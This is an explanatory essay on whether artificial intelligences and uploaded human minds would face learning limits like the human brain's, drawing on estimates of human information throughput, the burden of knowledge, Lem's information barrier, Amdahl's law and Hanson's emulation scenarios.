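# Would a non-biological intelligence face limits on learning like those of the human brain?

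## What limits how much a human mind can learn?

Knowledge absorption is taking in information, keeping it, and connecting it with what one already knows so that it becomes usable. Humans do this slowly. A surgeon trains for more than a decade to master one area of medicine, and then has perhaps thirty years to use it. Whether this slowness comes from the brain in particular or from learning in general is an open question, and it matters for two kinds of non-biological mind. The first is the artificial intelligence (AI) that companies already build. The second, still hypothetical, is an emulation, or upload, which is a working copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. A mind's substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or chips.

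Most AI systems in 2026 are built on language models, which are neural networks (large webs of simple arithmetic units) that engineers train to predict text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called parameters or weights, which store what the model has learned. A model can also use text that a user gives it, up to a maximum length called the context window. Each conversation starts with the same weights and an empty context window.

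Absorbing information has several stages, and a learner can be quick at one and slow at another. Suppose a medical student reads that grapefruit interferes with a certain drug. The student has to see the sentence and pay attention to it, which is intake, and remember it until a patient needs it, which is storage. The fact becomes much more useful once the student connects it with the enzyme that breaks the drug down, because the same enzyme explains several other interactions. Someone also has to test whether the claim is true, usually a researcher in a laboratory years earlier. The slowest stage is the bottleneck that sets the speed of the whole process.

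### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers single out one item from about a million, and eight bits make a byte.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about 10. Its simplest example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six that a choice among dozens of keys could carry, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on that predictability, and their speed drops sharply when the text is a string of random letters.

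In *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister told The Transmitter that "throughput" means the highest rate at which information can pass through a person, from sensory input to motor output. Formally, it is I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the uncertainty about which action a person will take next, and H(A|C) is the noise, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For example, whether a finger strikes a key in 91 or 92 milliseconds doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate.

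Zheng and Meister use tasks that separate looking from moving to address the suspicion that thought is fast and only the fingers are slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder needed 5.5 seconds to memorize one.

| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
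|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following a talk | 160 words a minute, 1 bit per character | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
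| Speaking, across 17 languages | information per syllable times syllables per second | 39 |

The figures vary nearly tenfold, so 10 is only a rough summary of the range. The speech figure is also somewhat high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. The reading rate may be a better guide for someone who learns mostly from books, though it includes letters that the reader doesn't retain.

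The sensory figure in the comparison comes from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this signal, so the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. Using the optic nerve's rate reduces the gap from a factor of a hundred million to a factor of ten million, but the smaller gap is almost as puzzling.

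The main published objection is that the lower figure leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise a comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for this kind of control. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble all need a flow of corrections that typing tests don't measure. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight". The objection therefore barely weakens the estimate as a limit on book learning. It matters more for learning the violin, because much of that learning takes place in circuits the estimate leaves out.

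Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements were made through a natural body and a fixed task, and that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist behind them, though nobody has measured one. Jiang also observes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a background, because a few words bring to mind a large structure the listener already has. The number of bits received can therefore understate how much a well-prepared listener gains from them.

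Some learning never passes through awareness. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a perfect adjustment would amount to log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example favours a low estimate, because the orientation of edges is a very simple statistic, and telling voices or faces apart must involve far richer ones. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation of raw input instead, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who found that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. How much of that input shapes the brain is unknown. Zheng and Meister concede that experience might bypass the channel of 10 bits per second, but say that no one has convincingly explained how.

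Measuring learning in bits also calls for caution. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about its spread into other fields, according to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*. Bits measure how surprising a message is, regardless of its value. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a letter of English about one, so by this measure a page of random digits contains more information than a page of Darwin.

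### What stays, and where

A person who learned 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours a day would learn about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, in 80 years. Zheng and Meister assume a full century of learning without sleep and still get less than 4 gigabytes.

People keep much less than they take in. In *How Much do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used measured rates at which material enters and fades from long-term memory to estimate how much people retain. Landauer also estimated it from how much information people would need to perform as they do on tasks that draw on memory. The estimates were around a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. That is about a seventeenth of the lifetime intake above, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from very different methods.

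Measured retention also depends on how people are tested. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2015) reported that students lost an average of about 28 percent of school learning on one type of factual question, but 16 percent when they had to recognise the right answer. Neither average shows how forgetting increases with time. A 40-year-old will have forgotten more school history than a 20-year-old.

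Compared with these numbers, the brain's storage capacity looks far too large. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and most neuroscientists think that memories are stored in the strengths of these connections. If each synapse can take on enough distinct strengths to hold 5 bits, the total is 5 × 10^14 bits, which Zheng and Meister round to 50 terabytes. A person also inherits information, at most 0.8 gigabytes if every letter of the genome shaped the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that this inherited information and a century of experience together come to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the apparent capacity.

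Part of the explanation is that 50 terabytes is an upper limit. The estimate assumes that every synapse can take any strength regardless of the others, but most such combinations would not make a working brain. Living tissue may also store memories inefficiently, spreading each one over a great many synapses, and the surplus capacity leaves plenty of room for that. Counting synapses may even be the wrong way to measure capacity. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, collects reasons to doubt that synapses alone hold long-term memories. One is that most of the tiny spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region central to memory, disappear within two weeks. Cook proposes that memories are stored in the machinery that reads genes, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Wherever memories are stored, people seem to run out of time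 to learn long before they fill the available storage.

Working memory, a far smaller store between intake and long-term memory, holds whatever a person has in mind at the moment. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that it holds seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

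However, a single item can hold a lot of information. Psychologists call such an item a chunk, meaning anything a person can treat as one unit. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters recall positions in chunks that novices lack. Masters have no more slots than beginners, but they fit more of the position into each one. Earlier knowledge therefore makes it easier to take in related knowledge, which helps to explain why experts can skim a paper that would take a newcomer a week, but are slow again in a neighboring field.

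Thought is also narrow in that it is serial. People at a party follow one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. Zheng and Meister find no good explanation for this. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause, since a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions and the prefrontal cortex has about a billion. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer one body towards one place, and that human thought inherited this design. If so, the narrowness comes from how the brain is organised rather than from slow cells.

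### Time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three constraints. Time is limited, because a person lives for less than a million hours. People often have to learn much faster than that, since someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been killed before seeing that many. Computation is limited, because each person has one brain and cannot add another when a problem gets hard. Communication is limited, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

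The constraints make one another worse. A slow computer can finish a long calculation if it has enough time, and many slow computers can share the work by exchanging intermediate results. People have limited time, and they can exchange results only through words and gestures, which convey information slowly.

Machines need not have any of these limits. Griffiths gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned straight into another.

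Griffiths treats the human constraints as more than defects. Learning from a few examples, breaking a problem into subgoals, teaching and language all look like ways of coping with them. Any Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but those solutions fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that tight limits on energy and working memory push brains towards compact, general codes. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has made a related argument that narrow bandwidth aids abstraction.

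### The climb to the frontier

These limits matter more as the amount to learn grows. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation's discoveries add to what the next must master before it can make its own, a growing requirement he calls the burden of knowledge. Newcomers can respond by studying longer or by specializing more narrowly, but those who specialize need colleagues who know the rest.

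Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents do not list birth dates, so Jones looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a public-records website and found matches for about 56,000 people. Among inventors who first appeared in the data after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Team size grew from 1.73 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and grew in all 36 technological categories. Specialisation, measured by how rarely people who invent alone switch fields from one patent to the next, rose by about 6 percent per decade.

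More surprisingly, inventors started at about the same age in deep and shallow fields. The average age at first invention was 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, and it was nearly the same for nuclear technology and furniture. Team size differed more, averaging 2.91 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. Jones also estimated how much knowledge each patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more earlier patents had larger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less. Jones's explanation is that people would avoid a field that demanded many more years of study for the same expected income, so the length of training evens out across fields and the deeper ones divide the work more finely.

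The evidence is limited because the inventors with known ages are not a random sample, as Jones acknowledges, and patents record when people invent but not what they had to learn first. Larger teams could also reflect cheaper communication or new habits of sharing credit. But those trends would presumably affect most fields, so they would not by themselves explain why teams are largest where the chain of earlier patents is longest. That pattern is the best reason to take the burden of knowledge seriously as a cause. An earlier study of celebrated innovators, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005), found that the productive part of their lives was getting shorter because they started later.

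### Which limits belong to biology

Several of these limits are plainly facts about human beings, and nothing in the idea of learning requires them. People die, sleep, hold only a few chunks of information in mind at once, and can pass on what they know only by explaining it.

Other limits do not depend on neurons. Any learner needs evidence, and reading faster does not provide the results of experiments nobody has run. Testing whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years takes ten years. Any finite memory can hold only a limited amount. Connecting knowledge also gets harder as knowledge grows, because a thousand facts can form about half a million pairs and a million facts about half a trillion. No learner examines all of these pairs, so every learner has to choose which ones to examine.

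Some limits are harder to classify as specific to biology or more general. Serial thought may come from the brain's layout, which a faithful emulation would copy. Another limit comes from cognitive load theory, a branch of instructional psychology. *Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System* lists among its principles the "narrow limits of change", roughly that a large body of stored knowledge can safely change only a little at a time. The theory presents this principle as common to all natural information-processing systems, including evolution by natural selection. If so, the limit would not be specific to brains, but it might still not apply to artificial systems.

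The burden of knowledge is only partly biological. How much there is to learn depends on how much others have discovered, and any newcomer would face that. But each of Jones's inventors also starts from nothing, because a human being "is born with little knowledge and absorbs information at a limited rate". A mind that could begin as a copy of an expert would skip most of this learning, but would still have to learn whatever the expert did not know.

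## Why might the limits move instead of disappearing?

A machine that could read every paper on strokes in an afternoon would not have a medical student's limit on how much they can read. But if the papers left open a question that only a ten-year trial could answer, the machine would still need ten years to learn the answer. People who say that learning will always have limits can mean three different things.

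The claim that a non-biological intelligence would face limits like the brain's may mean that the same limits would recur. Such a mind would then think serially, hold only a few things in mind or learn slowly, for much the same reasons as people do. To support this claim, researchers would have to measure the same stage of learning in minds of very different design and find similar limits. One clear counterexample would refute it for that stage. GPT-3 already provides one for intake, the stage of taking in information, because it trained on more text than a person could speak in 5,000 years.

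Saying that the limits move may also mean that new limits of similar severity replace the old ones. In that case, the machine reads thousands of times faster but takes almost as long as before to produce a tested, usable piece of knowledge, because another stage now holds up the work. Testing this claim requires measuring the whole process before and after the change, not just reading speed, and looking for signs that work is piling up before one particular stage.

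People who say the limits would move may mean only that limits exist somewhere, perhaps so far off that they hardly matter. The best evidence for such distant limits would be a calculation showing that they lie far above anything a mind needs. Steadily rising performance is weaker evidence, because performance can rise steadily and still level off soon afterward.

### Lem's information barrier

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem argued in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that a limit on learning would return after every attempt to push it back. He was writing about a whole civilisation, which learns through its scientists.

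The argument starts from information theory, where a channel can carry only so much information in a given time. Lem treated science as the channel that connects a civilisation with the world, and each additional scientist as another small channel. A civilisation that wants more information recruits more scientists, but they produce findings and questions of their own, which take still more scientists to deal with. Lem estimated that the number of scientists doubles every ten years.

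Adding scientists also yields diminishing returns. By Lem's figures, discoveries doubled only every thirty years, while the number of scientists would grow eightfold in that time, so each discovery would take four times as many scientists as before.

Eventually a civilisation runs out of people to recruit as scientists. The number of scientists can then grow no faster than the population, while the amount to investigate keeps growing as fast as before. Lem called this point the "information barrier". Beyond it, a civilisation has to leave promising research undone without knowing what it will miss.

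Lem compared the danger of abandoning fields of research to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which a group that buys only half the tickets may win nothing. But a random half would hold about 500 prizes, and the chance of its holding none is roughly 1 in 10^301. The danger is more plausible if the prizes are bunched together, because a society that abandons whole fields would lose every prize in them. Lem cited penicillin and X-rays as evidence that nobody can tell beforehand which fields contain the prizes.

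Lem thought that an army of artificial researchers would "defer a crisis but not overcome it", because they would do the same kind of science in the same way, and nobody can add to their number forever. At Lem's rate of one doubling per decade, a thousand times as many researchers, or about ten doublings, would last a century, and a million times as many would last two. For most purposes, a limit two centuries away is remote. The delay would be much shorter, though, if machine researchers also sped up the growth in what there is to investigate, as the feedback in Lem's argument suggests they would.

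Lem wanted to change the structure of science instead. His most radical proposal was an "information farm" that would extract information from nature without passing it through any brain, human or electronic. The model was biological evolution, which has accumulated working designs in genes without any mind understanding them. Lem admitted that the idea was highly hypothetical, but thought nothing else could fully overcome the barrier. But evolution tests its designs by whether organisms survive, which takes generations, so an information farm would still need trials even if it could work without understanding.

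Lem expected the growth curve to bend in thirty to seventy years, between 1994 and 2034, but was careless with some of the supporting numbers. Lem wrote that at the current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Fifty years is only five doublings, a factor of 32, so about 3 percent of all people would already have had to be scientists in 1964. Lem also expected the number of scientific journals to grow from 100,000 to a million by 2000, but doubling every fifteen years gives only about 530,000.

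The mechanism has held up better than the numbers. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The number of researchers needed has therefore doubled roughly once per decade, which is close to Lem's rate, and Jones's growing teams of inventors fit the same pattern. But the industry found those researchers and chips kept improving, so in this field the returns fell without any barrier appearing.

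AI agents have begun doing research within the period in which Lem expected science to reach the barrier. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. As a result, nobody will find out whether science done by people alone would have reached the barrier by 2034.

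### Who reads the results?

More researchers also produce more work that someone has to read. In a 1971 essay, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. Long extracts from the essay appear in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015).

Simon concluded from this that a computer reduces the demand on an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it puts out. *Information and Attention* quotes Simon as calling such a system an "information condenser". A program that reads 500 papers and returns one page meets this condition. If it returns 600 new hypotheses, its users have more to read than before.

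In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Reviewing the results, correcting them and fitting them into the rest of mathematics is now the slow part. By Simon's test the release increased the load on mathematicians. But many of the proofs also come in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who only wants to know whether one of those theorems is true can read the statement and skip the proof, which saves a lot of attention, although understanding why it is true still requires studying the proof.

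Simon was concerned with human readers. If another machine reads the manuscripts, and engineers can increase its attention by adding computers, the shortage of attention need not arise. His argument therefore implies a limit on how quickly people can absorb what machines find, but not on how much the machines can absorb. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) describes a related paradox in Lem's work, in which a civilisation can keep control of its fate only by relying on minds it cannot fully understand.

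### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering describes what happens in general when one part of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl considered a program that many processors can share only in part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents, gives it in this form:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the fraction of the work that the processors can share, N is the number of processors, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. To derive the formula, suppose the job takes one unit of time on one processor. With N processors, the shared part takes p/N instead of p, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is p/N + (1 − p), and S is 1 divided by that total. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which it can never exceed.

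The same formula applies to any process in which one part becomes N times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent on reading and thinking and 10 on experiments.

| Change | Reading and thinking (weeks) | Experiments (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| Thinking 1,000,000 times faster | under 0.001 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.0 |
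| Thinking 1,000 times faster, experiments twice as fast | 0.09 | 5 | 5.09 | 19.6 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, a tenth of the experiments | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 | 92 |

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent reading and thinking and 10 spent on experiments. A mind that reads and thinks a thousand times faster would finish its 90 weeks of work in about 15 hours. The project would be only 9.9 times faster, because the experiments would still take 10 weeks, which is now 99 percent of the total. Another thousandfold gain in thinking speed would save only about 15 more hours. Doubling the speed of the experiments would make the project almost twice as fast.

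Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, made a similar calculation for a 36-month project in biomedicine. They assumed 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three months that cells or animals need to grow or respond. If AI makes only the mental work a hundred times faster, the project takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the share spent waiting for cells or animals rises from 8 percent to 83 percent. Under these assumptions, no technology could make the project more than 12 times faster, because those three months cannot be shortened.

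The speed-ups in the calculation come from the best published results on individual tasks, and nobody has yet observed them across a whole project. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the speed-ups were plausible, and seven thought they were too high for running experiments and for forming hypotheses. Even if AI made the mental work only ten times faster instead of a hundred, and the laboratory work stayed the same, the project would still take only 14.4 months instead of 12.2. The experts' own projects had lasted 72 months on average, with 73 percent of the time spent on mental tasks, so the assumed split between mental and laboratory work was realistic for this small group.

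### When a faster mind changes the work

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, in which extra effort at one stage cannot replace work at another. This description fits a program that has to produce a particular output, but it fits research less well, because researchers decide what to do next as they go.

A mind capable of a thousand times more thinking could use some of it to choose better experiments. If it found that a tenth of the planned experiments would settle the question, the project would take 1.09 weeks and the speed-up would rise from 9.9 to 92 (last row of the table). It could also run experiments at the same time when none depends on another's result, or replace some with simulations. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out simulation because its effects are hard to predict, so their ceiling applies only to research as people do it now.

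Substitution has limits too. In the last row, experiments still take up 92 percent of the time. A simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, and DeBardeleben notes that those have to come from the world. More thought can extract more from existing data, but if two answers fit the data equally well, somebody has to make a new measurement to decide between them.

Another way around Amdahl's law is to do more work instead of finishing sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people tend to give a faster computer a bigger problem. If the mind in the example spends its full 90 weeks thinking, it does 90,000 weeks' worth of thinking alongside the same ten weeks of experiments, which is about 900 times as much total work as before. How much more it learns depends on how useful the additional thinking is without additional data. It may be very useful in mathematics,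 but in pharmacology the returns would probably fall off much sooner.

DeBardeleben makes the most detailed current case that new limits will replace the old ones. When reasoning becomes plentiful, DeBardeleben argues, science will run short of good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, validation of results, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. In one example, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a new material and simulations reduce them to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time for two.

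DeBardeleben also raises the serious objection that capable agents should get better at choosing and validating too, since both involve reasoning. The reply is that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an institution. This answers the objection for two of the four limits but concedes much of it for the other two. Institutional authority mostly restricts what people do with knowledge, though institutions can also decide which experiments go ahead. Access to the physical world is therefore the hardest of the four limits for a learner to avoid.

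Progress in fields that need no such access suggests what happens without that limit. In the degree–diameter problem, mathematicians look for the largest possible network given a maximum number of links per point and a maximum number of steps between any two points. A public table tracks the records for 126 combinations of these two numbers. By 7 October 2026, its maintainers had logged 192 new records that year across 80 of the combinations. DeBardeleben cautions that the older entries are incomplete and that the table does not prove AI caused the surge. Still, one would expect such a surge where a computer can both propose an answer and check it.

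### The case for remote limits

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the advantages of digital minds. Some come from hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres per second, far below the speed of light in an optical cable. A computer can also have more components than would fit in a skull, more storage, better reliability and additional sensors. Other advantages come from software. Engineers can edit it, copy it and add new modules, and the copies can share memories and goals. These comparisons show that the human brain is far from any general limit on hardware, although they do not show how much faster a digital mind would think, because a processor cycle is not a thought.

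Genewein and colleagues give a shorter list of six advantages, all of which grow with computing power. Most correspond to a human limit from the previous section.

| Advantage | What it allows | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Reading at 28 to 45 bits per second |
| Internal processing speed | Faster thinking, or many lines of thought at once | One line of deliberate thought |
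| Working memory and memorisation | Far more material in mind, and recall of large parts of the internet | About four chunks in mind, perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory |
| Independence from a particular computer | Moving to a larger or more efficient machine | One brain for life |
| Lossless copying | Copies that start with everything the original has learned | Newcomers who start with little knowledge |
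| Sharing of experience | Direct exchange of recorded experience or training updates | Speech at about 39 bits per second |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. The three factors are roughly 1.5, 2.5 and 3, which multiply to a little over 11. If tenfold growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase ten billion times. This growth would also change Lem's problem of recruitment. The chip industry took decades to increase its researchers eighteenfold, but at this rate a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Genewein and colleagues point out that more compute would provide only the mental part of research, and that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments.

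One report concludes that AI is unlikely to level off around the human level, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together. It argues that even if each system stopped at human level, engineers could run millions of them and divide difficult problems among them. This leaves open whether a single system would level off near human level. The report also discusses possible obstacles, including a shortage of training data, dependence on human concepts and the time that physical experiments take, but does not settle how large each would be.

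All six advantages remove or loosen a human limit, which is strong evidence that a non-biological intelligence would not simply face the same limits. They are weaker evidence that its remaining limits are far off. Faster reading, a bigger memory and easy copying speed up only part of the learning process, and by Amdahl's law, the overall gain depends on the part that stays slow.

### Could the ceiling be close?

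In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) questions whether a limit higher than the human one must be much higher. Walsh expects limits that emerge from complexity as well as those set by physics. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, an observed relation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to this limit or far below it.

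Walsh is right that a distant physical limit does not guarantee that a mind can get anywhere near it, but not knowing where a ceiling lies is no reason to expect it nearby. Human intelligence depends on skull size, the energy a body can spare and the length of a life, so a general ceiling just above it would be a remarkable coincidence. Walsh argues in the same essay that human intelligence is nothing special, which makes the coincidence harder to accept. Dunbar's number is also an odd example of a fixed ceiling, since it rises with brain size.

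In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by as many as 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under an outside force. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the question. So any ceiling on what groups of machines can do in mathematics lies above what human mathematicians had managed on this problem, though one result cannot show how far above.

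Walsh also argues that speed alone is not enough, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. The example shows that speed cannot supply a missing ability, but speed could still help a mind that can already learn what people learn. At a thousand times human speed, such a mind could do 80 years of study in about 29 days, if the study required only reading and thought.

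Another argument concerns diminishing returns. If successive improvements add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of an AI system's original intelligence, the system can improve forever without ever doubling it. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on also keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit. So whether diminishing returns create a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which nobody has measured for intelligence in general. Walsh used the argument against the idea of runaway growth, and still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

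## Would an uploaded human mind learn any better?

An emulation would replace the brain's material but keep its design, so it would show which human limits come from each. If an uploaded person could still hold only about four things in mind at once, slow brain cells could not be the cause of that limit.

Researchers use "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". The State of Brain Emulation project's *Research Report* (2025) defines a simulation as matching the outputs of the original, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal processes. A program that answers emails just as a particular doctor would is a simulation. An emulation of the doctor would also have a working counterpart of the doctor's neurons and their connections.

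The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that an uploaded copy of a human mind would be intelligent. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow natural laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. A good enough emulation would behave roughly as the original did, and so would behave intelligently. Some critics reject the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial system that uses the same processes. If his argument works, the copy should also learn as the original did, since learning is part of how a person behaves.

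### What speed changes

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, over a range from a millionth to a million times human speed. The typical em in his scenario runs a thousand times faster than a person.

| | Person | Emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
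|---|---|---|
| Ten years of study, by the calendar | 10 years | 3.7 days |
| Ten years of study, as the learner lives it | 10 years | 10 years |
| Items held in mind | About 4 | About 4 |
| A one-week experiment, as the learner lives it | 1 week | 19 years |

The em would still need ten years of its own time for lectures and revision. It would forget as much from month to month as its original did, and it would need three attempts at a proof that took the original three. Chalmers therefore does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better in kind.

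An uploaded mind could slow down or pause during a 19-year wait for an experiment's results, so it wouldn't have to experience all 19 years, but the results would come no sooner.

An em that runs faster than a human brain experiences far more time before any given date. How much it could learn in that time depends on how long its mind stays able to learn.

### Would an emulation grow old?

Hanson thinks an em would remain competitive for a few centuries of its own time. At a thousand times human speed, three centuries pass in about 110 days.

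Hanson's reason is that complex systems become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. Someone who spends decades in one job builds new habits on top of old ones, so changing an early habit disturbs the later ones that depend on it. When the job changes, a younger em with fewer habits can learn the new way more easily. The old em then retires, usually to run at a slow speed that costs very little, and a younger one takes over. Hanson's later essay *More than death fear decay* describes the replacements as copies of fresh scans of young humans and calls the figure of a few centuries a guess.

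Human ageing offers some support. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, peaks at around 20 and then slowly declines, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Older Workers Possess Unique Cognitive Strengths*. Crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge and experience, often peaks after 40. Florida State University's *At What Age are Workers too Old?* describes similar declines from the twenties onward in working memory, reasoning and mental speed. Studies that follow the same people over time show a gentler decline than studies that compare people of different ages, perhaps because generations also differ in schooling and health.

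This pattern would appear if experience made minds rigid, but also if brain tissue wore out. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, notes that aging brains lose neurons and connections, hormones run low, and inflammation sets in. About one in three people who reach 90 have dementia. An emulation need not copy any of these processes. Lemire also offers an economic explanation: people who can already earn a living from what they know gain less from learning something new.

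Studies of ordinary ageing can't easily separate the effects of experience from those of physical wear, because a 70-year-old has had 70 years of both. Muscles and livers also decline with age, though they don't learn as a brain does, so human ageing is weak evidence that experience itself causes the brain's decline. But an emulation would have to copy the rules by which synapses change, or it could not learn at all. If those rules make old patterns steadily harder to overwrite, the emulation would also become rigid, even without physical wear. A scan of an old brain would also preserve whatever damage had already happened.

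Software is a better test, since it has no tissue to wear out. Hanson argues that repeated updates make a program more fragile, until its owners find it easier to start again. Lemire's main counterexample is Linux, an operating system that began as a tool for one kind of personal computer. By 2015 it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and it ran much of the internet. Lemire attributes this growth to its division into modules. If a phone makes no sound, a programmer can look for the fault in a sound driver of a few thousand lines and ignore the rest.

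Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. On this view, Linux grew so large because its core architecture suited a stable problem and hardly had to change. People usually have to start over when a new problem needs a different architecture.

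The distinction is sensible, but it can explain almost any outcome, because the architecture is judged suitable or unsuitable by whether the program lasted. Lemire proposes a fairer test, which is whether heavily modified software ages faster than software that people rarely touch, but neither of them has figures for this. Linux is evidence that decades of change need not ruin a system, but we can't infer from one famous success how often such change does.

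Hanson acknowledges an exception in biology, where species that can live in many environments seem to stay adaptable over very long periods even though their members age. They do this partly by replacing those members, much as Hanson expects employers to replace ems. Rigidity might therefore end one em's career without ending progress in its profession, although each replacement would have to learn a good deal again.

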